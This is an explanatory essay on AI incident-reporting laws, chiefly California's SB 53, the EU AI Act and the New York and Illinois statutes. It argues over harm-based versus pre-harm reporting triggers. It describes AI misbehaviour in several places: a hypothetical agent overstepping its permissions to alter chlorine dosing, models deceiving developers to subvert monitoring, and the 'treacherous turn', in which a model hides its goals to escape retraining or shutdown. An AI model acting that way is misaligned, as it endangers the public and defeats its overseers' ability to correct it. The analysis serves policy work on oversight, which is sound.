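# Catastrophic AI risk and the case for reporting duties that apply before harm occurs

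## What triggers a report under current AI laws

AI incident reporting means passing information about failures or misuse of AI systems to a body that can learn from it or act on it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had incident reporting, some of it compulsory and some voluntary, but compulsory reporting for AI is much newer. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that address catastrophic risk and target the companies that train the most capable models.

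Most current AI laws require a report only after someone has been hurt or something has been damaged. Critics think this is too late for a technology whose first serious failure might kill many people or be irreversible. Defenders answer that earlier duties would rest on speculation, would be hard to enforce and would impose burdens that outweigh their benefits. What must be reported now depends on a few phrases in the laws' definitions.

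A reporting duty sets out who must report, what event starts the duty (the reporting trigger), which authority receives the report, and by when. A harm-based trigger applies only after a death, an injury, damage or some other listed harm has happened, while a pre-harm trigger can apply before any harm occurs.

Of the four parts, the trigger most affects what an authority learns. A shorter deadline brings reports in sooner, but it doesn't require anyone to report an event that falls outside the definition. Wei and Heim give an example from American data-breach law. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, so companies there followed the law without reporting thefts, even when the thief had also taken the encryption key, and the authorities did not learn of them. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1 percent in states that closed this gap.

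### From hazard to harm event

Wei and Heim divide an incident into four stages: hazard, situation, near miss and harm event. A hazard is a condition in the system that could lead to harm. It becomes a situation when the system is exposed to an outside environment where the harm could occur. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that caused harm.

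Suppose a developer notices in testing that its AI agent, a model that operates software on its own, finds and uses someone else's password when it lacks permission for a task. This behavior is a hazard. A situation arises when a water utility installs the agent to manage maintenance orders on a network that also holds the passwords for the chemical dosing controls. One night the agent cannot close a work order, finds the dosing password and raises the chlorine setting. An engineer notices and turns it back before any water leaves the plant, which makes this a near miss. It would have been a harm event if people had drunk the water and fallen ill.

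The last two stages differ mainly in where the engineer was sitting. The agent did the same thing for the same reason, and an investigator would learn nearly the same lesson from either night. Near misses are also far more common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18 percent did minor or temporary harm and under 1 percent did major harm. If AI failures are distributed similarly, which nobody has shown, a reporting duty limited to major harm would exclude almost all of them.

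The stages also differ in who knows about them. In the example, the developer knows of the hazard, the utility knows of the situation and the near miss, and a local doctor may be the first to know of the harm. A duty that binds only the developer therefore works for the later stages only if someone tells the developer about them.

Wei and Heim use "incident" for both near misses and harm events, and call hazards and situations "issues". Legislators have mostly chosen a narrower meaning. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that most definitions written for policy, including those of the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), require actual harm, while some broader ones include events that only had the potential to cause harm. The narrower meaning matches practice in other industries. According to Wei and Heim, compulsory reporting in those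 industries generally covers severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's law is the model for the other two American statutes, so its wording deserves a close reading. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, puts the duty on every "frontier developer". That is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The reportable event is a "critical safety incident", and the definition has four limbs:

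- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), or their modification or exfiltration, if it "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury";
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

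The statute's definition of a critical safety incident includes provisions on model weights and loss of control, but both apply only if someone is killed or injured. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a leading model and nobody has yet been harmed, the theft is not a critical safety incident under the weights provision. The loss-of-control provision likewise doesn't cover an agent that escapes its developer's control and spends a month on outside servers without injuring anyone. The statute doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could also dispute whether it had occurred.

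The catastrophe limb uses SB 53's separate definition of "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The limb applies only after such a risk has materialized and harm has resulted. One could argue over whether that harm must itself pass the 50-person or billion-dollar mark, or whether lesser harm from the same chain of events would be enough.

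These triggers cover property damage only narrowly. An autonomous cyberattack that wrecked $200 million of equipment but hurt nobody would not trigger a report under the weights or loss-of-control provisions or, on the stricter reading, under the catastrophe provision.

That leaves deception, the one limb with no casualty in it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), which tests existing rules against scenarios, singles it out as the only trigger in SB 53 or the EU AI Act that now works without confirmed harm, apart from a partial exception in the EU law for fundamental rights. It is a real pre-harm trigger, though a narrow one, because a developer must find every one of its conditions met:

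- The model must have used deception. An agent that breaks through a barrier quite openly does not qualify.
- The deception must be directed at the frontier developer, and must serve to subvert the developer's own controls or monitoring. Fooling a customer or an outside company is not enough.
- It must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. What a developer provokes in a deception test stays unreported, however alarming. Deception that turns up unprompted in a test of something else is not within the words of this exception.
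- It must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which leads back to the 50 casualties or the billion dollars, now as a matter of probability. No figure in the statute fixes how large an increase is material, and the first person to decide will be somebody at the company.

In the water plant example, the developer would not have to report to California the hazard it found in testing or the installation at the utility. It would not have to report the near miss either, because although the agent used a password that was not its own, the controls it bypassed were the utility's and not the developer's. If the agent had also falsified the activity records it sends to the developer, the deception provision could apply, depending on whether one altered chlorine setting demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Once people fall ill, the loss-of-control provision probably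 applies, provided the developer hears of the incident.

That proviso has a weakness common to harm-based triggers. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* describes cases in which the developer sees the dangerous event, such as a theft of weights or a model giving someone help with a weapon, but cannot see what follows because the harm happens outside the developer's systems. Under the weights provision, a developer would have to discover both the theft and a death that resulted from it, perhaps a year later and on another continent.

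A developer ordinarily has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be a police or public safety agency. The 24-hour rule mostly does not require reports before harm, because it applies only to "a critical safety incident" and the event must therefore already fit one of the four limbs. If someone is about to use stolen weights in an attack, for example, the theft does not fit until the attack has injured a person. Under the harm-based limbs, the short deadline therefore serves to warn of further casualties after the first.

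The report can be brief. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend it later. Members of the public may also file reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

A second reporting duty follows a schedule and doesn't depend on an incident, so it provides information before harm occurs. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the same office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. A company could mention a near miss in its summary, but the provision doesn't require it to.

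The statute's trigger is much narrower than its stated purpose. In its findings, the California Legislature calls timely reporting essential so that authorities are "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and describes a government able to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. Yet three of the trigger's four limbs require a report only after harm has occurred. The mismatch resulted from negotiation. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the bill's last committee hearing, lists among the changes made "to address opposition concerns" a narrowing of some incident categories to "those that actually result in harm".

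SB 53 has two definitions of "critical safety incident" that are easy to confuse. The second, in the chapter on whistleblowers, does not affect what a developer must report. It helps determine which employees the chapter protects, since a "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. In this definition, the clause on model weights also covers damage to property. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* cites the whistleblower version.

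### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more kinds of harm than California's definition but does not include deception. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes: a person's death or serious harm to a person's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition has no 50-person threshold, so one death is enough, and so is serious property damage well below a billion dollars.

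Each of these is an outcome. The rights category is the closest to an exception, because a company can breach an obligation, for example by running a discriminatory hiring tool, before anyone can show a measurable injury. That matters a lot for everyday AI but little for catastrophic risk. The near miss at the water plant would again go unreported, because disruption to critical infrastructure counts only if it is serious and irreversible, and the engineer reversed it.

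Two sets of companies have duties based on this definition. The first is providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in hiring, policing and infrastructure. Article 73 requires them to report an incident to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if a person has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Wei and Heim think this approach may suit severe AI incidents generally, since it gives officials early notice without waiting for an investigation.

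Article 55(1)(c) is the provision that bears on catastrophic risk. It applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the same companies that California calls frontier developers. They must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. Reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Providers must report "without undue delay", but the provision doesn't set a number of days.

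The definition fits these companies poorly because it was written for AI systems in use, where a malfunction injures a patient or stops a power station. The worrying events at a model developer are often different, such as theft of the weights. The Commission has partly addressed this with guidance that counts cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents. A breach can occur without any injury, so a company that follows the guidance will report some events that Article 3(49) alone does not cover. But the guidance is not binding. A provider that reported a death late would violate the Act, but one that did not report a theft that had so far caused no harm could argue that none of the Act's four listed outcomes had occurred.

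### New York and Illinois

An amendment replaced most of the original text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that carried the amendment, repeats California's four reporting triggers almost word for word and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same computing threshold. As in California, a theft of weights must result in death or bodily injury to trigger a report, and deception is the only trigger that doesn't require death or injury.

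New York gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second starting point is useful because a company could otherwise delay the deadline by delaying its formal determination. California counts from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when discovery took place. New York has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger as California, and in both states it applies only if a critical safety incident already exists.

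The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the act closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act and adds a compulsory independent audit. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general's office. The deadline is 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, according to *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, an announcement by the Illinois Senate Democrats, the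 sponsor's party. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the effective date as 1 January 2027 but adds that many of the substantive obligations begin only in 2028.

New York and Illinois kept California's trigger but set an ordinary reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. The shared trigger helps companies, which can train their staff on one definition, but an event missing from California's list is likely to be missing in all three states.

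### Federal law and the rest of the world

In an explainer of 16 September 2026, CNA found no single federal law aimed at developers of highly capable AI and no general requirement that they disclose dangerous model behavior, deceptive conduct or alarming new capabilities that have not already caused concrete harm. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to require such reports, but it had not become law. In October 2026, federal guidance defined a "control incident", without requiring harm, as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches its task or oversight limits without an operator or adversary directing it.

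Some older federal and state rules weren't written for AI but can still require a company to report an AI incident. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. The data-breach laws are a precedent for reporting before harm occurs, since they apply even if nobody has misused the data yet. But these federal and state rules are meant to protect investors and personal information. According to CNA, a company that discovers alarming behavior by an AI system in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly if no data leaked, no investor or consumer lost anything, and no industry-specific rule applies.

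Elsewhere, the most common arrangement is to have no reporting duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined twenty jurisdictions that are not leading AI powers, including France, Germany and India, and recorded 105 findings on serious incident reporting. Of these, 27 were provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting, and 78 were confirmed absences. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, although two of them, France and Germany, are covered by the EU's. None of the instruments it mapped had a threshold for frontier models comparable to SB 53's. The comparison does not cover China, where generative AI rules from August 2023 require companies to report "illegal content" to the government, according to Wei and Heim. That trigger depends on what a model produces and does not require an injury, but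 illegal content is very different from catastrophic failure.

It is unclear how many countries explicitly require reports of near misses. The most recent broad comparison is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 with evidence up to 31 August. It rates 24 countries and finds that six have "relatively stable arrangements" for "risk incident reporting and near-miss sharing mechanisms". Near-miss coverage is one of six facts behind the rating, and no tier requires it. A country earns the second-highest tier with an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of handling specific incidents. For the highest tier, it must also have arrangements for sharing information, plus either near-miss coverage or official responses to incidents in public databases. A country whose law requires reports only after harm occurs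 could therefore be among the six, while one that requires near-miss reports but has never published its handling of a case would be excluded. Because the assessment gives results only for the combined rating, the number of countries that cover near misses could be higher or lower than six.

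## Why a duty tied to harm could come too late

The case against harm-based triggers has four steps:

1. Authorities collect incident reports mainly to prevent the next failure or to limit it.
2. Under a harm-based trigger, a company has to report nothing until one of the listed harms has happened.
3. The first such harm may be catastrophic or irreversible.
4. Authorities may therefore receive no report while anyone can still prevent the catastrophe.

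The conclusion follows but is weak, because step 3 is only the claim that the first harm *may* be catastrophic, which is true of many technologies. A legislature would want to know how likely a catastrophic first harm is and whether an earlier report would have changed anything, and the four steps leave both questions open.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists three purposes of reporting: to make people aware of the risks, to push developers toward safer practices, and to give policymakers enough information to respond, ideally before a risk has matured. All three concern future failures, so a report required only after harm could come too late to serve them. Reports can also help to compensate victims or assign blame, and a report made after harm isn't late for those purposes, since without harm there is nobody to compensate.

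Step 2 is close to true by definition. The argument is about what a duty guarantees, and officials may still hear of an event through a voluntary report, a journalist or the scheduled summaries that large developers send to California.

In step 3, "the first harm" has to mean the first harm of the relevant *kind*, such as the first injury that someone causes with stolen model weights. It can't mean the first harm from any AI system, which happened long ago. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database, a public collection, already held more than 2,000 reports of AI harms. It covered only tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near misses, much as the statutes do. Step 3 therefore depends heavily on which failures belong to the same kind.

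### Three ways of being late

A report can come too late because the first harm is the worst, the harm is irreversible, or the harm stays hidden until it is large. Each problem calls for a different change to what triggers the duty to report.

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives an example in which the first harm would also have been the worst. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. If it could, no smaller fire would have come first, so even a duty triggered by very little harm would have come too late. Before the test, people could have reported only the concern itself or the calculations behind it.

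Irreversible harm may begin with only minor damage, but by then a decisive step has already happened. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every infected animal. They soon published the work. The virus doesn't affect humans, but some suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. Nobody can recall a published method or a copied file of model weights. Thieves may have made any number of copies before their theft hurts someone and becomes reportable in California. To avoid this delay, a reporting duty would have to apply as soon as the weights are copied.

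Hidden harm poses a different problem, because it may be growing and still reversible while nobody knows about it. One of Bostrom's scenarios is an engineered virus that combines a long latency with high mortality. Suppose, as an invented example, that one person catches such a virus and dies three weeks later, and that cases double every three days. Cases have doubled seven times by then, so about 128 people have caught it. If the duty to report starts with the death, a report made a day later reaches officials when there are about 160 cases, and a report made 15 days later reaches them when there are about 4,000. These figures are optimistic, because someone must also work out that an AI model helped to make the virus. Even a threshold of one death, the lowest that a law counting deaths could set, would lead to a late report here.

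Slow harm can also follow a disaster that everyone notices. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, reports that the Chernobyl nuclear accident killed two workers within hours and 22 within the following month, while one estimate puts the eventual deaths from cancer at 4,000. By that estimate, the cancer deaths were more than a hundred times the early deaths.

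### Disasters that leave no lessons

Societies usually make dangerous things safer by learning from accidents, and harm-based reporting follows the same approach. Bostrom argues that this approach fails for existential risks, which he defines as those that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, because "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He calls the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it "unworkable", and says that people must instead foresee new threats and accept the moral and economic burdens of acting first. He lists an AI with badly chosen goals among these threats.

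He adds that existing institutions may be a poor guide because they developed in response to other kinds of danger, and that people may find it hard to take such risks seriously when they have never seen such a disaster. Lowering an existential risk also benefits everyone on Earth, so whoever pays for it gets only a small fraction of the benefit, and markets may provide too little risk reduction. That is a reason to make reporting compulsory, since a developer bears the whole cost and embarrassment of its own report.

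Bostrom's argument does not carry over directly to the laws now in force. His paper isn't about reporting, and the disasters it addresses are far more extreme than SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. He counts Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical disaster and both world wars among the disasters that people have learned to manage by trial and error. On his account, then, a society could learn from an AI failure that killed 60 people, or 6,000. A report made after the harm would be too late for the victims but could still help protect others. The strictest version of the argument, that a late report is worthless, therefore holds only for harms from which nobody recovers. For a catastrophe as the law defines it, the argument has to be that learning from the first disaster is unacceptable when a less harmful way to learn was available.

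Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, starts from a less extreme category, the rare catastrophic risk. His title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each have a reason to overuse it. Societies can overcome that kind of tragedy, he notes, because experience teaches them to act together. Rare catastrophes give them little or no experience to learn from, and he names three sources of neglect:

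- the "unavailability heuristic", by which people discount a danger when no example of it comes to mind;
- "mass numbing", where concern fails to keep pace with the number of possible victims;
- "underdeterrence", where the threat of punishment is too weak, as it might be if the damage exceeded anything the culprit could pay.

Wiener's main normative claim is that the better case for acting early rests on the inability to learn from experience. Debates about precaution usually focus on uncertainty, with one side saying that nobody knows the technology is dangerous and the other that nobody knows it is safe. But even a very uncertain risk may not justify special precautions if the first few accidents will be small and instructive. Waiting is a mistake when people will not be able to learn from accidents in time, and on this view a supporter of early reporting has to show that AI poses that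 kind of risk.

Wiener also observes that experts worry more than the public about these risks, whereas the public usually worries more than experts about dangers it has seen. A legislator who waits for public concern may therefore not act until after a disaster. But Wiener warns that precautions can be misplaced and can create catastrophic risks of their own, so an early trigger still has to justify the burdens and risks it creates.

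### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended nearly the opposite view, that people make life safer by taking risks. He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing harms, with resilience, which means learning from errors and recovering in better shape. He thought resilience was usually the better choice.

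Wildavsky (1979) argued in *Trial Without Error* that there is no learning without error. He had set out his reasons in a letter to *American Scientist* after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. The first models of any machine are unreliable, and engineers remove the faults as they gain experience. If fear of error reduces the number of trials, more faults remain. The harms that might occur are also endless compared with those that have occurred, so a society that guards against all of them will use up the resources it needs for the disaster it failed to foresee. He also expected that as precautions became more expensive, small firms would drop out and a few large organizations would handle all the risk in the same way, making their uniform response likely to be "as wrong as it is late".

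Anticipation also requires a lot of knowledge. In an encyclopedia article on Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky say that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. They think it is often impossible to know all this.

This objection is serious, but Wildavsky made an exception that covers many of the disputed cases. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) argue that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. They worry about where to stop, since there is no limit to the possible disasters. The 1979 letter suggests a rough limit, which is to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they come. Wildavsky and Bostrom would therefore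 both anticipate a harm from which nobody could recover, but they would disagree about how many such harms there are.

A reporting duty also differs from the rule Wildavsky attacked, which was that nobody may try a new technology without a guarantee against error. A reporting duty doesn't stop anyone from trying one. A developer can keep building models after reporting that its weights were stolen or that an agent broke out of its test environment.

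His own premise also seems to favor earlier reports. He says that people learn from errors, and an error need not hurt anyone, as in the near miss at the water plant. If the utility and the developer keep that near miss to themselves, other operators can't learn from an error that has already happened and did almost no damage. Near-miss reporting would give a society more errors to learn from for each person hurt, which seems likely to make it more resilient.

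A company also needs to know less to report an event such as a theft. It has to know that the theft happened, but it doesn't have to predict what the thieves will do or how likely they are to do it. The authority that receives the report will have to consider those questions, but it will have an actual event to assess.

Two parts of the objection still hold. A duty to report anything that might lead to catastrophe has no clear limits and would invite reports of imagined disasters, so a workable duty must specify recognizable events that trigger it. A burdensome duty could also discourage the trials that Wildavsky valued, especially at small companies.

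The historical record does not settle how much credit trial and error deserves for preventing catastrophes. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) asked why risky civilian technologies in the United States had produced close calls but no catastrophes, and whether luck or deliberate protection was the reason. If it was luck, the close calls were warnings and trial and error deserves little credit. Even if it was protection, we would still need to know how much of that protection came from foresight and how much from earlier accidents.

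### The chance that the first reportable harm is a catastrophe

Wildavsky's view works best if small failures come before large ones. A simple calculation illustrates how often that would happen. It is not a forecast, because nobody knows the true distribution of harm from frontier AI.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, note that catastrophes tend to be rare and their distributions "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme outliers are much more common than under a bell curve. A standard way to describe such a tail is a power law, in which the share of failures that kill at least *x* people is proportional to *x* raised to the power −*a*. The exponent *a* determines how quickly failures become rarer as they get larger. If *a* is 1, failures that kill at least 100 people are a tenth as common as failures that kill at least 10. If *a* is 0.5, they are about a third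 as common, so the tail is fatter.

Now let *r* be the smallest number of deaths that triggers a report and *c* the number that counts as a catastrophe. Among the failures that kill at least *r* people, the share that kill at least *c* is

(*r* / *c*)^*a*

If the size of one failure doesn't depend on the size of the last, this is also the chance that the very first reportable failure is a catastrophe. Taking *c* as 50 deaths, roughly the figure in SB 53, gives these results:

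| Smallest harm that triggers a report | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 2% | 14% |
| 10 deaths | 20% | 45% |
| 25 deaths | 50% | 71% |
| 50 deaths | 100% | 100% |

In the bottom row, only catastrophes are reportable, so the first report is about a catastrophe. In the top row, with a threshold of one death and the thinner tail, the first report would concern something smaller than a catastrophe 49 times out of 50. A low harm threshold therefore answers a good part of the argument that a duty tied to harm could come too late, without any pre-harm trigger.

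How much it answers depends on the law. The EU AI Act counts a single death, and the weights and loss-of-control provisions in SB 53 need only one injury, so the top row applies to those events. But on the stricter reading of SB 53's catastrophe provision, the $1 billion threshold puts a cyberattack that damages property and hurts nobody in the bottom row. If the legislature set the threshold at $1 million, the same formula would give 0.1 percent for *a* = 1 and about 3 percent for *a* = 0.5. On this reasoning, a drafter who is unwilling to adopt a pre-harm trigger should at least lower that threshold.

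The table may still overstate the value of harm-based duties, because it assumes that people will act after a single report. A low threshold helps much less if the authority learns slowly. Suppose the authority takes a pattern seriously only after five reports. With a threshold of one death, the chance that at least one of those five already involves a catastrophe is about 10 percent for *a* = 1 and 53 percent for *a* = 0.5.

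Requiring reports of near misses makes it less likely that the first report will concern a catastrophe, because it adds reports of events in which nobody dies. If one reportable event in ten kills someone, that chance falls from 14 percent to 1.4 percent with the fatter tail and from 2 percent to 0.2 percent with the thinner one. The case for reporting near misses is therefore strongest if AI harms are very unequal in size, since the chance then falls by more percentage points.

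### When small failures have different causes

The calculation's weakest assumption is that all failures are draws from one distribution, and that a failure that kills 50 people differs only in size from one that kills a single person.

Suppose that chatbots sometimes give bad medical advice that kills one or two people at a time, and that any catastrophe will come from thieves who use stolen weights to design a pathogen. Reports of the bad advice would reach the authority first and would count as early warnings in the formula. But even a thousand of them would reveal nothing about how well the developer guards its weights. There might be no smaller attack first, because people who want to kill thousands don't usually begin by killing one. For that kind of failure, lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to one changes nothing, and the chance that the first reportable harm of that kind is a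 catastrophe goes back to 100 percent.

The assumption is more reasonable for accidents with AI agents. The same model may handle deliveries for one customer and chemical dosing for another, and if it tends to ignore the limits of its task, it could do so in both places. A small delivery accident would then be evidence of a risk in chemical dosing. But a later model may fail in ways that its predecessor could not, and a model that concealed its behavior until it could do great damage would cause no small accidents beforehand. Researchers disagree about whether AI failures would give visible warnings.

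So a low harm threshold would probably work better for careless accidents than for deliberate attacks. This is a problem for harm-based laws because SB 53 lists weapons and cyberattacks among the routes to catastrophe. When there are warning signs before an attack, they are often preparations, such as a theft or an attempt to get a model's help with a weapon, and these wouldn't meet even a low threshold because no harm has occurred yet.

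### Whether a report leaves time to act

An early report can also be useless if the catastrophe follows too quickly or the person who receives the report can't act on it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* (2025), SB 53's reporting rules are meant to let governments intervene before incidents grow into catastrophes. That is possible only if the company can discover and report the event, and officials can understand the report and respond, while the catastrophe can still be prevented.

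Suppose, again with invented figures, that thieves steal a model's weights and need 60 days to prepare an attack, and the company notices the theft on day 20. Under California's present wording, the duty to report begins on day 60 at the earliest, when the attack hurts someone. If the theft itself had to be reported, California's ordinary 15-day deadline would require a report by day 35, leaving officials 25 days to warn likely targets. New York's 72-hour deadline would require the report by day 23, giving officials another 12 days.

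The time available to respond varies widely between threats. According to Ortega, an attack on critical infrastructure could bring down the electricity grid within hours of its launch, whereas the 68 deaths after a Soviet anthrax leak in 1979 came within six weeks. A report can do some good in six weeks but not in a few hours, whatever the deadline, so a useful report about a grid attack would have to concern something that happened before the launch. Ortega proposes that companies notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most, and that the agency coordinate emergency containment where appropriate.

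The second half of that proposal, the government's capacity to handle reports, matters as much as the first. Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving such reports needs the technical skill to analyze them, the legal authority to respond, independence, and enough security to keep dangerous information from leaking. They describe this capacity as a new "muscle" that governments have yet to develop. An office with two analysts and no power to issue orders might read the report on day 23 and still have done nothing by day 60.

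A company cannot report a theft before discovering it. If the company in the example had noticed the theft only on day 65, even the broadest trigger and a one-hour deadline would have produced a report five days after the attack.

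## Whether warnings would come before a catastrophe

A reporting duty with a low harm threshold gives early notice only if small AI failures come before large ones, and a duty that applies before harm helps only if somebody can see a failure before it hurts anyone. AI researchers have argued about both points for years, mostly in online essays and comments. They call the events they disagree about "warning shots", which here means AI failures short of catastrophe that are visible and alarming enough to change what people believe or do.

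Whether warnings would come before a catastrophe involves three questions: whether smaller failures will happen, whether people will recognize them as warnings, and whether anyone will act. Someone can expect plenty of failures and still think governments will ignore them. A legislature drafting a reporting duty needs to answer each question separately, because a duty can bring a failure to an official's attention but does little by itself to make the official respond.

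### Whether smaller failures would happen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of the most capable AI, answer "maybe" in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But they don't expect a warning from an AI able to kill everyone, because it would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to shut it down. They argue that any disaster people survived would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. They also doubt that damage grows in proportion to ability, so an AI that was a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might do nothing alarming.

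A related worry is deception. Suppose a model has acquired a goal that its developer would reject, and it can predict that the developer will retrain or shut down a model that misbehaves. Its best plan is to behave well while it is weak and pursue the goal openly only once it is likely to succeed, a pattern that researchers call a "treacherous turn". Such a model has a clean record until the catastrophe, but a safe model would have the same record, so the record is not evidence of safety.

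People who expect visible failures answer that this plan takes patience and good judgment. Companies replace their models often, so a model that waits may lose its goal in retraining before it is strong enough to act. It might also be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at predicting whether anyone will notice. And if many models could make an attempt, the first to try is probably one that overrates its chances, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. A shrewd model could allow for this and wait longer, so the argument gives reason to expect early failures but doesn't guarantee them.

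IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with three researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, describes loss of control as gradual. A model might withhold information, then mislead people, then act against their intentions, while seeming normal most of the time. The researchers sort the warning signs into five levels of severity. At level 3, people can still intervene and correct course. At level 4, they may be losing that ability because the system may be hiding what it does or working against its safeguards, and real harm may have occurred. On this scale, a law that requires reports only after harm might not apply until people were already losing the ability to reverse the problem.

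Estimates of the chance of a warning shot vary widely. In the comments under Soares's *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Thomas Larsen put it below 10 percent, while Eli Lifland put the chance of at least one at 75 percent. Both said they were writing quickly, and they may have had different events in mind. Lifland had come to think that a failure could be a useful warning even if it only loosely resembled the danger researchers fear most.

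Both sides could also be right at different times. Weaker models might fail openly for years, and a later model might then conceal its failures until it could do great damage. A drop in reported failures would then be hard to interpret, since it could mean that developers had fixed the problem or that models had become better at hiding it.

### When a pre-harm trigger adds information

These views have different consequences for a reporting duty. The table divides 100 possible routes to an AI catastrophe among three cases, using invented numbers.

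| What comes before the catastrophe | Routes | Harm-based duty | Pre-harm duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller, reportable harm | 40 | Report | Report, perhaps earlier |
| Visible failures that hurt nobody | 30 | No report | Report |
| Nothing that anyone can observe | 30 | No report | No report |

If small harms reliably come before a catastrophe, a duty to report only after harm occurs may be enough, provided its threshold is low. A duty that applies earlier could still alert the authority sooner and spare the first victims, but the authority would learn of the danger either way.

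If no observable warning comes before a catastrophe, neither duty produces a report. This is a problem for anyone who supports early reporting because of the treacherous turn, since the more completely a model hides its intentions, the less a company has to report, whatever the law requires. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem because they propose to stop building such systems.

A duty to report before harm occurs adds most when people can observe failures that have not yet hurt anyone. With these figures, an authority could get a report on up to 70 routes with the duty, compared with 40 without it. The gain of 30 routes falls to 15 if companies notice only half of the harmless failures, and to 3 if officials also respond effectively to only one report in five.

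If governments respond poorly to reports, duties to report before and after harm are both less valuable. That is a reason to wait for harm only if reports of harmless events would distract officials from serious ones. Officials may well respond more readily when someone has been hurt, but a law can require reports of both kinds of event.

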